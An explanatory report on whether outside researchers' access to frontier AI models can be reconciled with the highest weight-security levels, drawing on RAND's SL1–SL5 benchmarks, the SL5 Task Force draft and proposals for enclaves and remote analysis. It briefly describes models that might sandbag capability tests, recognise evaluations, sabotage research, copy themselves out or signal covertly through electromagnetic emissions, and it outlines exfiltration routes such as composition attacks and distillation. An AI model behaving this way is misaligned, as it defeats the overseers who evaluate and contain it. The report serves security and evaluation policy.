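# Whether outside research access is compatible with the highest security levels for AI model weights

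## Model weights, security levels and kinds of outside access

Outside research access lets academics, evaluation organisations, government institutes and others outside an AI developer study one of its models. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, such access can conflict with the developer's effort to prevent theft of the model. For example, a team that suspects a new model of deliberately underperforming on tests for dangerous abilities may want to record what happens inside the model as it answers, and perhaps to retrain parts of it. If the developer expects a foreign intelligence service to try to copy the same model, it will want to reduce the number of people, programs and network connections with access to it. Granting the team's request would increase all three. The question is whether the developer can give the team what it needs and still keep the intelligence service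 from copying the model.

### What a thief gets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) that supplied much of the later vocabulary, concentrated on them for two reasons. First, the weights are the product of everything expensive about a model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) once the model exists. Second, weights are easier to guard than most of the alternatives. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, but not a file measured in terabytes. Most people who use a model also never need to read the raw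 numbers, so the developer can put a restrictive interface between them and the file. Much of the argument over outside access is about how far this is also true of researchers.

A developer cannot recall or disable stolen weights, or stop the thief from copying them. RAND counted one leak of a frontier-class model, arguably two: Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. We can learn little about determined thieves from either leak. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, pointed out in an interview (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris 2024) that Meta had been giving Llama to almost anyone who asked, and that Mistral had also been lax with its model. The Mistral leak is relevant to outside access because, according to the company's chief executive, the person who posted the weights worked for a customer and so had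 authorized access to them.

When model weights are stolen, the developer loses the controls it has over misuse through a normal interface. It can monitor the requests customers send to a model on its own servers, filter the answers and close accounts. A thief runs the model on his own machines and can remove trained-in refusals with some further training. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report, that possessing the weight file lets the thief use the model's capability immediately, without doing any research. Nevo granted that a stolen model loses some of its value in a race between countries once a better model appears, but a model that could already help someone do something terrible can still do so.

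Query access and access to the weights are not perfectly separate. RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs parts of the model from its responses, and distillation, in which an attacker trains a second model to imitate the first. Both can start from ordinary queries, so even the most limited access carries some risk of copying, though far less than handing over the weights file.

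### Five attackers, five levels

Attackers' budgets vary enormously, so RAND sorted their operations into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. The figures below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Attacker category | Rough scale of one operation | Matching security level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts them |
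| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3: likely thwarts them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from several professions, one year, $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover | SL4: likely thwarts most of them |
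| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly thwart most of them |

RAND defined SL1 to SL4 by the attacks a system can "likely" stop, but defined SL5 more weakly, by the attacks one could plausibly claim it stops. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful they care about most. The top-tier attackers discussed in the debate over outside access are those at OC5.

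An insider is someone who has legitimate access to an organisation's systems and turns it against the organisation. Insiders differ from crime syndicates, but RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same. Each of RAND's categories includes the capacities of all the ones below it, so a developer at SL5 still has to defend against insiders. An SL5 system has to withstand a state that may also have an insider, and to the security team, an outside researcher with a badge is one more person that state could recruit.

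To work out what each level requires, RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They cover malicious code, stolen credentials, flaws in access controls, ways around those controls, AI-specific attacks, eavesdropping, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers and the recruitment of people. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that are not public.

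RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 by the count in the report's conclusion). Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and six came from national security agencies. For each attack, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation in each category would be to carry it out against an average technology company with only SL1 protections. RAND then showed them the draft scores for comment and held workshops where they could argue with one another. It assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose matching attacker category scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop. Eight attack vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company could reasonably ignore them only if it was worried about criminals and not states.

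The resulting benchmarks reflect expert judgment and are not tested guarantees. RAND called them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." The scores are also not true averages. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors and were encouraged to choose ones they disagreed with. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, from which the researchers estimated a "center of mass". RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, so it could not be tested.

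The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but on SL4 and SL5 some held that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In his interview, Nevo reported an even more optimistic view, that standard industry practice is enough against the most capable states, and said that known examples rule it out. He thought the claim that nothing can stop such states was slightly overstated, because they have sought some information and failed to get it. He described the uncertainty between those two positions as huge. One reason is that the best operations rarely become public, so a count of known attacks will understate what such attackers can do.

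Two of the disputes matter directly for outside researchers. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number of people with authorised access to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The experts also disagreed about output limits, which cap how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. Some considered them an extremely useful barrier that would barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would harm that work. Any claim that outside access is plainly compatible or incompatible with SL5 therefore depends on questions that RAND's experts did not settle.

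Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and added a parallel set for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with government specialists and security staff from AI companies, has begun to define specific controls for the top level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026.

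### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful scale of outside access. It distinguishes what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they get, and combines the three into cumulative access levels.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
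| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 ("black-box") | Send queries and read answers, including to versions without safety training; read the model's written reasoning; switch safety filters on or off | Minimal: for example the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also fine-tune the model on their own data, see the probabilities of output tokens, and see the responses of safety filters | Substantial: for example detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
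| AL3 ("white-box") | Also read and change the model's internal states, and retrain it towards goals of their own choosing | Comprehensive: for example full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which is a typical case of AL1. They had about a week, well short of the scale's minimum. Apollo saw low rates of deception but worried that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Such a suspicion is hard to settle from the model's answers alone, which is one reason evaluators ask to examine its internals.

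AL2 also has precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, details of how their safeguards work, known vulnerabilities and the scores that safety filters assign to requests, so that the institutes could search for weaknesses more precisely. Charnock and colleagues consider this level "clearly within reach" of frontier companies. However, it reveals more about the model. Token probabilities, for instance, can let an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

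Examples of AL3 come from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers have uncovered harmful behaviours in these models that queries missed, and have read a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box work on closed models as of January 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that many evaluators do receive direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, but that they tend to have deep relationships with the developer, for instance as its employees. The two accounts are compatible if "outside" excludes evaluators with such ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes grey-box and white-box access for third parties as "currently highly limited".

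The access scale records what researchers can see and change. It leaves open where the work happens and who holds the file, and for security those are the decisive facts. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can offer white-box methods through an interface, with the weights staying on its own servers, or on its premises. So it helps to keep three activities apart:

- Querying a model means sending inputs and reading outputs.
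- Running approved analyses on its internals means that a researcher specifies a measurement, say the activations at one layer for a thousand prompts, and the developer's system carries it out and returns the result.
- Working freely with the weights means that a researcher runs code of his own devising on them, alters them and looks at whatever turns up.

A service that runs a wide range of approved analyses could come close to AL3 without giving anyone outside the company direct access to the weight file. It would still be worse for exploratory work, because researchers often do not know in advance what to measure.

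AL3 also involves a second kind of secret, contained in internal reports and details of the training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that valuable know-how can leak through a short conversation, which a barrier designed to stop terabytes of data from leaving would not prevent. An evaluator with full documentation and no access to the weights could still take information that a rival state would want.

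### Three things called an enclave

Discussions of secure access use the word "enclave" for three different things, and proposals are easy to misread as a result.

A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a region of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) defines it as protecting code and data even from the operating system. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives a private signing key from them. Each time the enclave starts, the chip also creates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data.

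Attestation is a cryptographic proof from the hardware of which device and which code are running. Before sending anything secret, users check that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the fingerprint of the running code matches the code they agreed to, and that the proof is not a replay of an old one. They still have to take some of the scheme on trust, because the manufacturer and the machine's operator could defeat it together, a leak of the chip's secrets would break it, and outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers of the chip's software from source to check them.

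Trask and colleagues used such an enclave, on an Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud, to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against safety prompts that Google was not allowed to see. The evaluators received aggregate scores and never saw the weights. Their access was limited to queries, the shallowest kind, even though the hardware was sophisticated. A hardware enclave controls who can see what, and it can protect studies that use either shallow or deep access.

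A research enclave is a controlled environment in which outside researchers work on a model they cannot take away. It could be a locked room at the developer's offices or a monitored remote connection, with or without hardware enclaves. An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works in this way on the developer's premises or in its systems, under its security rules.

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues define the Weight Enclave as the isolated part of a developer's network that holds every system with direct access to protected weights. Around it is a larger protected network with an air gap, meaning that it has no network connection to the outside world. The draft places interpretability work, the study of a model's internal mechanisms, inside the Weight Enclave along with training. Many outside teams want to do interpretability work, which under the draft would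 take place where the controls are strictest. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat.

### Which access, against which attacker

Whether outside access is compatible with the highest security level depends at least on which kind of access the research needs and which attacker the developer must withstand while granting it. A team that measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests can work through queries, while a team that looks for hidden mechanisms may need approved analyses or free use of the weights. A locked room with screened visitors and logged commands might be adequate against a crime syndicate but might fail against a state that can spend years and a billion dollars on compromising a visitor, a supplier or the hardware.

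## What the highest level requires of anyone who works with the weights

RAND and the SL5 Task Force wrote their requirements for the top level with a developer's own staff in mind. An outside researcher can at best expect the same treatment as an employee, so this section starts with what an employee could still do under these rules.

### RAND's benchmarks

RAND's levels are cumulative, which means that a developer at SL5 also applies every measure from SL1 to SL4. The measures that matter most to researchers begin at SL3. From that level on, not even authorised staff may read the weights file directly, because anyone who can read it can copy it. They have to work in one of three ways:

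- They call functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For fine-tuning, RAND suggested one function that runs the model forward from a given input and another that passes training corrections back through it.
- They run code of their own on a server that restricts total output, for instance to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.
- They work freely on an isolated computer or network, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

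Certifying functions is hard because a seemingly harmless one can expose the whole model. If a function returns a single weight by its position, a researcher can copy every weight by calling it enough times. RAND also pointed out that popular software for interpretability research fits none of the three arrangements, because it gives users full access to the weights. Researchers would therefore lose their usual tools two levels below the top. The isolated room offers the most freedom, but RAND would admit no more than 50 people to it.

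Under RAND's SL4, the weights sit inside "protected setups", each of which can be a single device or a whole data centre. Every connection to the outside passes through special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. It accepts simple requests for inference (running the model on an input and returning its answer) and, if necessary, for training. Physical limits such as low-bandwidth cables keep total output per year below a small share of the weights' size, perhaps 5 percent. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues can object. Any interaction that does not match a small set of known behaviours sets off an alarm, and a good deal of exploratory research would probably do so.

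Two further SL4 measures would stop most white-box work by outsiders if a developer applied them literally. RAND wanted the weights to run inside a hardware enclave, once suitable ones exist, with code that outputs only the model's response, which excludes activations. RAND also called for a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected setup. Read literally, this policy rules out direct outside access to the weights at SL4 and, because the levels are cumulative, at SL5, the highest level. However, RAND did not define a third party, so an embedded evaluator on a contract might or might not count as one. It also gave no specific argument for the ban, and it offered all its benchmarks as a starting point for security teams to adapt.

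RAND described two ways to store the weights at SL5. One is a completely isolated network. RAND expected developers to train their models there and to do any research that needs direct access to the weights, including some interpretability research. People work there in person and never alone. Armed guards protect the area, and staff inspect every device about once a week for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. Information should leave only rarely. Several people have to approve each removal, the storage medium may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, and no more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave per month.

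The other way is a tamper-proof device modelled on hardware security modules, which guard highly sensitive cryptographic keys. It would perform inference and a restricted kind of fine-tuning but could never output the weights. RAND intended it for models in production and knew of no existing version. A researcher who wants to study a model's internals could do little with such a device, so under RAND's benchmark she would have to work on the isolated network.

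### The SL5 Task Force's draft

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard as a set of additions to the US government's main catalogue of security controls. NIST, which publishes the catalogue, scheduled Lisa Thiergart to present the draft at a workshop on AI data centres in July 2026 (NIST, 2026). Version 0.1 is deliberately limited to things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, because the Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of choosing to.

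The adversary is an OC5 operation, as in RAND's report. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind an AI company that is close to automating its own research and whose best models are increasingly worth more for in-house research than as a product. So they designed a network for training and internal use, with no publicly accessible components. Outsiders cannot query models kept this way through a public interface, so even AL1 access would need a special arrangement.

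The outer part of the air-gapped network surrounds the Weight Enclaves and can span several buildings and offices connected by encrypted links. Staff can prototype there with code that has not passed full human review, and AI models can run experiments in confined environments. Each Weight Enclave occupies a single facility and hosts training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability work. A researcher in the outer part can send a prompt to a model in a Weight Enclave through an interface and get an answer. If she wants to see what the model computed on the way to the answer, someone has to run code for that inside the enclave.

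### One request, from prompts to results

Suppose an outside researcher wants the activations at one layer for a thousand of her own prompts, to see whether the model can distinguish a test from real use. The company has agreed in principle and wants to help.

The rules first affect an outside evaluator's prompts. Thiergart and colleagues require all external data, including prompts and evaluation data, to wait in a staging area physically separate from internal systems until automated screening clears it. Human reviewers decide on anything the screening flags. For ordinary prompts this only means a delay. But the screening looks for jailbreak attempts, inputs meant to make a model break its rules, and Thiergart and colleagues treat these as malicious code. Safety evaluators write such prompts as part of their job. A reviewer could clear them by hand, but the draft contains no exemption for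 testing, so this is the first point at which the company might refuse part of an evaluator's request. The screening also makes it harder for an evaluator to hide her test questions from the developer, as Trask and colleagues did from Google, because the company's reviewers may read what she submits and keep samples of flagged material.

Next she has to get into the building. Everyone with access to the network, even to its outer part, works in what Thiergart and colleagues call a Red Zone. It is built to the US intelligence agencies' standards for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, radio shielding keeps signals in, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, so she has to leave her phone and, in practice, her laptop outside. Unless she has the highest of five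 clearance tiers, someone who does must escort her the whole time and log what she does. This slows her work and takes up the time of one of the company's most trusted employees.

The machines inside a Weight Enclave also stand in shielded racks, which have to weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. According to Thiergart and colleagues, this is because a state can extract information from a computer's electromagnetic emissions, and an advanced model might vary its own emissions to communicate covertly. The racks don't affect her request, but they show that the Task Force is worried about even very small leaks.

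The company could have its own staff run the measurement so that the outside researcher doesn't have to visit. Her study then becomes an approved analysis, and she depends on the staff's account of how they carried it out.

The rules on code will change how anyone runs the measurement. On an ordinary machine, a researcher would open an interactive session, load the model, record a layer, and use the result to decide what to record next. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves. Code runs there only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed, and the machines block anything not on the approved list. The researcher can write and debug her script in the outer network, perhaps on one of the lower-risk models allowed there, and then submit it as a finished job. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how long testing would take. If a company applied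 RAND's minimum of 24 hours for changes to weight-handling code, a cycle that takes minutes elsewhere would take at least a day.

A signed script might still fail at the hardware, because the accelerators, the chips that run the model, have to verify every small program that makes up a job. Even if every program passes, an attacker might combine individually harmless operations to smuggle data out, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. As defences, they suggest that the chip's firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, or the company could permit only fused kernels, which are bundles of operations that it has verified as a whole.

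Either defence suits a workload that repeats the same steps many times. Recording activations adds steps to the model's normal run and sends the results somewhere new, so each new kind of measurement could need its own verification. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these defences are feasible for the expected workloads, which include mechanistic interpretability. Current accelerators also lack some of the necessary security features. If the defences work for training and inference but not for interpretability, a company that followed the draft strictly would have to refuse her request at this point.

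If the company counts the job as a sensitive operation, as it probably would, two people then have to approve it. For operations on the weights, at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest clearance. This delays the work and gives a small number of custodians a say over every experiment.

Once the job has run, the activations are inside the Weight Enclave and she needs to get them out. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that a thief could not extract the weights within a useful time even if every other defence failed and nobody noticed. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for this limit. They leave each company to set it according to the size of its model and its view of the threat, and their appendix lists the thresholds as an open question. The method assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. If it isn't, they say, the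 company needs other controls.

Raw activations make that assumption harder to defend. If her prompts average 1,000 tokens and the layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, her recording is 20 gigabytes. That is two-fifths of the data RAND would allow out of the entire isolated network in a month. Recording a hundred layers of the same size would use up the whole allowance for 40 months.

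Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to process outputs inside the enclave and send out only what is necessary, such as aggregated results. She would probably have to accept summary statistics in place of the recording. The code that calculates them also needs testing and signing, so she has to choose the statistics before seeing any data. They also suggest saving bandwidth by stripping out the model's written reasoning and sending only its final answers. An evaluator would then lose access to the reasoning, which even AL1 is supposed to include.

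The results still have to get from the outer network to the researcher's own institution. Version 0.1 contains no procedure for this, and the nearest guide is RAND's rule that several people must approve anything that leaves. The reviewers would have to look at the content of her results as well as their size, because even a few lines of code can reveal an algorithmic insight, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn. In this kind of research, the statistics usually raise a new question, and she then has to write new code and submit it for testing again.

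### Where outside evaluators fit

Thiergart and colleagues do not mention outside evaluators. The outsiders they discuss are vendors, who need an escort, and external developers of hardware and other components, who are screened and given one of the five clearance tiers. A company could escort an evaluator like a vendor, or screen her like an external developer and let her do whatever her tier permits. The draft has no equivalent of RAND's policy that third parties never get access, but it does not entitle evaluators to access either.

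Version 0.1 deliberately leaves out most controls, so the lack of a control there is weak evidence of what the Task Force will eventually want. But some of what evaluators need may take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues stress that chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to manufacture, and that buyers cannot influence the design after that. If recording activations safely requires hardware support, such as a verified operation that exports them in a limited form, someone has to ask for it well before 2028. Evaluators who wait for a finished standard may find that the chips permit little besides inference and training.

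### A data centre that only runs models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. It relies on formal methods to prove mathematically that critical components meet their specifications. It also minimizes features, keeps the software fixed and restricts physical access. The researchers state that these constraints limit general applicability, and they recommend the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

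*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes how to arrive at a design of this kind. Steve Comer works at RAND, and William Young specialises in a safety engineering method that starts from the losses a system must prevent, not from a list of known attacks. They wrote out the steps of a data centre's work, removed every step and feature it could do without, then worked out what constraints the rest needed. The resulting centre runs intermittently, tolerates delays, has fixed software and no networking, accepts few physical inputs and keeps the number of people on site to a minimum. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited benefit.

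In a centre like this, the researcher could record activations only if the designers had built in a function for it, because the software is fixed and nobody could add one later. Tests that need only queries would be much easier to accommodate, because a batch of prompts can wait in a queue.

The plans also differ on whether to let people in. RAND's 2024 plan allows deep research by bringing researchers onto the isolated network in person, under supervision. The inference centre's security relies partly on keeping people out. A company that wanted SL5 protection both for running its models and for studying their internals would probably need two kinds of facility, and outside researchers would need access to the one with more people in it.

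### Whether a system in daily use can reach SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from the national security community to do so. It also judged that no one could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. In 2026 RAND's researchers hold that companies can already build secure inference data centres with proven technology.

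These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the later one covers a much narrower kind of system. An inference centre gives up connectivity, changing software and easy access, the features that make a system hard to protect. The later verdict is also still about a design, since the researchers recommend starting work on detailed plans and prototypes. It does little to remove the doubt about a commercial system, where thousands of customers send requests and engineers change the code every day. RAND's 2024 answer for such systems was the tamper-proof device that did not yet exist, and Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the public off the network.

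Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions open even for internal use. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. They consider the best available methods for detecting adversarial inputs insufficient against sophisticated attackers and do not know whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. They also doubt whether encrypted links between distant facilities can withstand attack by a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. A company's own security chief would certify that its facilities meet the standard, and they ask whether the certificate would mean much.

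Existing data centres are far from meeting these requirements. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a 2025 investigation which found that neither data centres nor AI companies could prevent a state from stealing model weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that future AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced states either, and that some security features have to be part of the design from the start. A company that turned away every outside researcher would still lack the chips, buildings and vetting that SL5 requires. The rules in this section therefore describe a facility that a company might run in a few years, and they are little help in judging how much risk an outside researcher would add at companies' current security levels.

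## Three views on whether outside access can fit

No company has yet built a facility that meets SL5, so the debate over outside access is partly about what to build. Some people think outside access conflicts with protection at this level, but they disagree about which should take priority. Others expect engineering to remove most of the conflict by letting researchers send analyses to the model and get limited results back. A third group would bring outsiders inside the secure boundary and vet and supervise them like staff. Few of these writers discuss SL5 by name, so we infer several of their positions from what they recommend.

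### Security first

SL5 protects weights mainly by reducing the people, code and connections around them, and an outside team adds all three. On this view, refusing a study also risks a smaller loss than allowing it, because a company can approve the study a year later but can never recall stolen weights.

RAND's advice suggests a division of labour in which outsiders test the security and employees study the model, though RAND does not state this view outright. Its SL4 policy is against third-party access. For immediate action, it told AI companies to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights, set up insider-threat programmes and have third parties simulate attackers. The last recommendation means that RAND does not object to outsiders as such, and a team that simulates a break-in needs no authorised access to the weights.

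Brass-Gershovich and colleagues went further in July 2026, when they applied the same reasoning to algorithmic insights. At their two highest levels, they expect companies to need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. They acknowledge that this would substantially restrict ordinary research. An academic who speaks at conferences and works with several developers would find it hard to follow these rules. However, their framework only describes what protecting a given insight against a given attacker would probably take. The company decides which insights justify those measures.

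The security-first case is stronger for insights than for weights. A company can centralise its weights on secured servers, as RAND points out, but it cannot take back what a researcher has learned. So this view gives a company more reason to deny a researcher the full internal documentation than to deny her a measurement of the model's activations.

A company can hold this view and still welcome outside testers, provided they only send queries. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, and that it gave third parties access through an interface to keep the weights and source code under control.

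### Scrutiny first

One can accept that secrecy and scrutiny conflict and conclude that secrecy should give way. If outsiders cannot examine a model, they cannot check the company's claims about it. If the model is dangerous and the company's own staff have missed this or kept quiet about it, postponing the study for a year would do more harm than the security-first side assumes.

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that when capabilities advance this quickly, transparency may be the only way for everyone else to learn whether companies are responding adequately. One of its examples concerns security. Anthropic's chief executive expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) to arrive in 2026, but Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses companies' safety work, noted that the company had no plan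 to reach by then the security levels that AGI would require. Outsiders also need to see inside a company to tell whether it keeps its promises to guard the weights.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds a concern about who decides. Presenting an issue as an existential threat can justify exceptional measures and letting fewer people make the decisions. AI companies currently set the terms of access case by case, and governments are trying to regain some control. If a company excludes outsiders because of the threat from state attackers, it also excludes the people best placed to judge whether that reason is sound.

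The most detailed recent argument for outsiders comes from Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 July. Nardo's subject is the "model access gap", the difference between the models a frontier company's employees can use and those available to outside safety researchers, auditors and others trying to make AI go well. Nardo expects the public's models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. A constant lag becomes more costly if AI speeds up AI research, because the models then improve more in each month. Using figures from a forecasting model by the group AI Futures, Nardo illustrates how much faster software research goes with the best internal model and with one three months older:

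| Date | Best internal model | Model three months older | Insiders' advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | 1.4 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 9 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 20 times |

The last column divides the first figure by the second. These are projections from a model that assumes very rapid progress, and Nardo thinks they overstate the gap, because outsiders will mostly do work that AI speeds up less than it does software development. Still, the direction of the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If it is right, equal access could be worth more to outside organisations than a tenfold increase in staff.

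Nardo lists five possible causes of the gap, in order of expected severity: companies never release their best models, release them late, add safeguards that do not apply to employees, charge too much or limit use, or withhold methods such as fine-tuning. Nardo expected safeguards to matter little, having seen no complaints about them from outside safety researchers, but several readers responded with complaints. One wrote that filters against cyberattacks had become "a huge issue" for their research on controlling AI systems. Others compared evaluators' access, noting that OpenAI had given METR, an evaluation organisation, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for its tests before release, while Apollo Research had no access to Anthropic's Claude Fable without its filters on AI research.

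Nardo's post doesn't discuss SL5, but it is relevant by inference because an SL5 network with no public interface would be a large new barrier between outsiders and the best models. Most of Nardo's argument is about using models to get work done, which only requires queries, so a company could close much of this gap in access without giving outsiders the weights. A commenter on the post also distinguished using models from studying them, and thought access for study was about equally important. Studying models depends more on fine-tuning, access to internals, and the ability to write the start of a model's answer.

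Nardo also doubts that better security would be enough to get outsiders access. Senior employees at AI companies had told Nardo that improving security was the best thing outside organisations could do. Anthropic then restricted its Mythos model to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, and chose them for the importance of the systems they defend. As Nardo remarked, a small safety organisation with the best security in the world would still not have been admitted. This is one case and concerns use of a model, but it is a reason not to assume that security explains every refusal.

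*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a scenario about the next decade and a half of AI, describes the trade-off between SL5 secrecy and public scrutiny most explicitly. It compares several regimes for a world in which the United States and China have agreed to slow AI development. Its preferred regime, "total research transparency", lets the public see nearly all code, methods and experiments. The supplement accepts that this rules out SL5 protection for algorithmic secrets. Under the most secretive regime that still permits new models, researchers and auditors live and work on site and may not leave or send information out. According to the supplement, this might achieve SL5 for those secrets, but the public could not then have an informed discussion of safety cases, which are developers' arguments that their systems are safe.

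They choose openness because they fear bad regulation more than secret rival projects. If information stays inside the companies, the only experts who can advise a government on the latest models work for the companies it is trying to regulate. They guess, very roughly, that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under their preferred regime and 14 percent under the most secretive one. They say they are not security experts.

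But even these strong advocates of openness would guard the *weights* against states, which is the protection SL5 was originally meant to provide. Members of the public could buy computing time inside the data centres and run experiments on unfinished models, while a cap on outgoing data kept the weights from leaving. They disagree with the security-first side mainly about methods and know-how.

### Sending the analysis to the model

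A company's own system can run approved analyses on an outside researcher's behalf. Supporters of this approach think outside access conflicts with security mostly because of how companies grant access today.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a March 2025 position paper, describes a "practical tension" between outside access and the security of proprietary systems that makes many developers hesitant to grant deep access. It proposes privacy for both the developer and the evaluator, which would also stop the developer from training the model to pass the evaluator's tests.

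Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that companies can "likely" mitigate the security risks. They consider leaks by evaluators possible but unlikely. Interfaces that keep the weights on the company's servers would remove part of the risk, and controls used in other industries can limit the rest: accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited by role, duties split between people, logs of every action, and confidentiality agreements. They also argue that companies already invite many assessments that no law requires, so the benefits of wider access might well outweigh its drawbacks.

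This last step is the weakest, because the assessments companies have invited so far mostly involved shallow access. They show that developers find queries worth the risk, but provide little evidence about AL3. Charnock and colleagues concede that white-box access carries the greatest danger. Activations and gradients (which indicate how to adjust each weight during training) could help an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even weights. They also raise a problem that no interface solves, which is that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

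*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) takes the same approach but deals more explicitly with state attackers. It places threats to remote evaluation on RAND's scale from OC1 to OC5 and adds a second scale for how much deliberate intent each one requires. Both scales run from an access key posted online by accident to a state using unknown software flaws to break into the evaluator's systems and steal the weights from there. A developer that relies on remote access therefore has to worry about the evaluator's security as well as its own.

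The kind of access that would satisfy this view best is what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box": the evaluator can indirectly run any process she likes on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They treat the problem as one of controlling flows of information, and match tools to each part of it:

- To hide the model while it runs, a company could use homomorphic encryption, which computes on scrambled data, or a hardware enclave. Tlaie and Farrell considered the first far from ready for modern language models and the second the most promising option, though nobody knew in March 2025 whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.
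- To stop results from revealing too much, it could add statistical noise to them, a method called differential privacy.
- To prove that everyone used the agreed model and reported the true results, the parties could check cryptographic fingerprints and keep logs that nobody can alter.
- To make theft slow and visible, the company could isolate the network and restrict its bandwidth.

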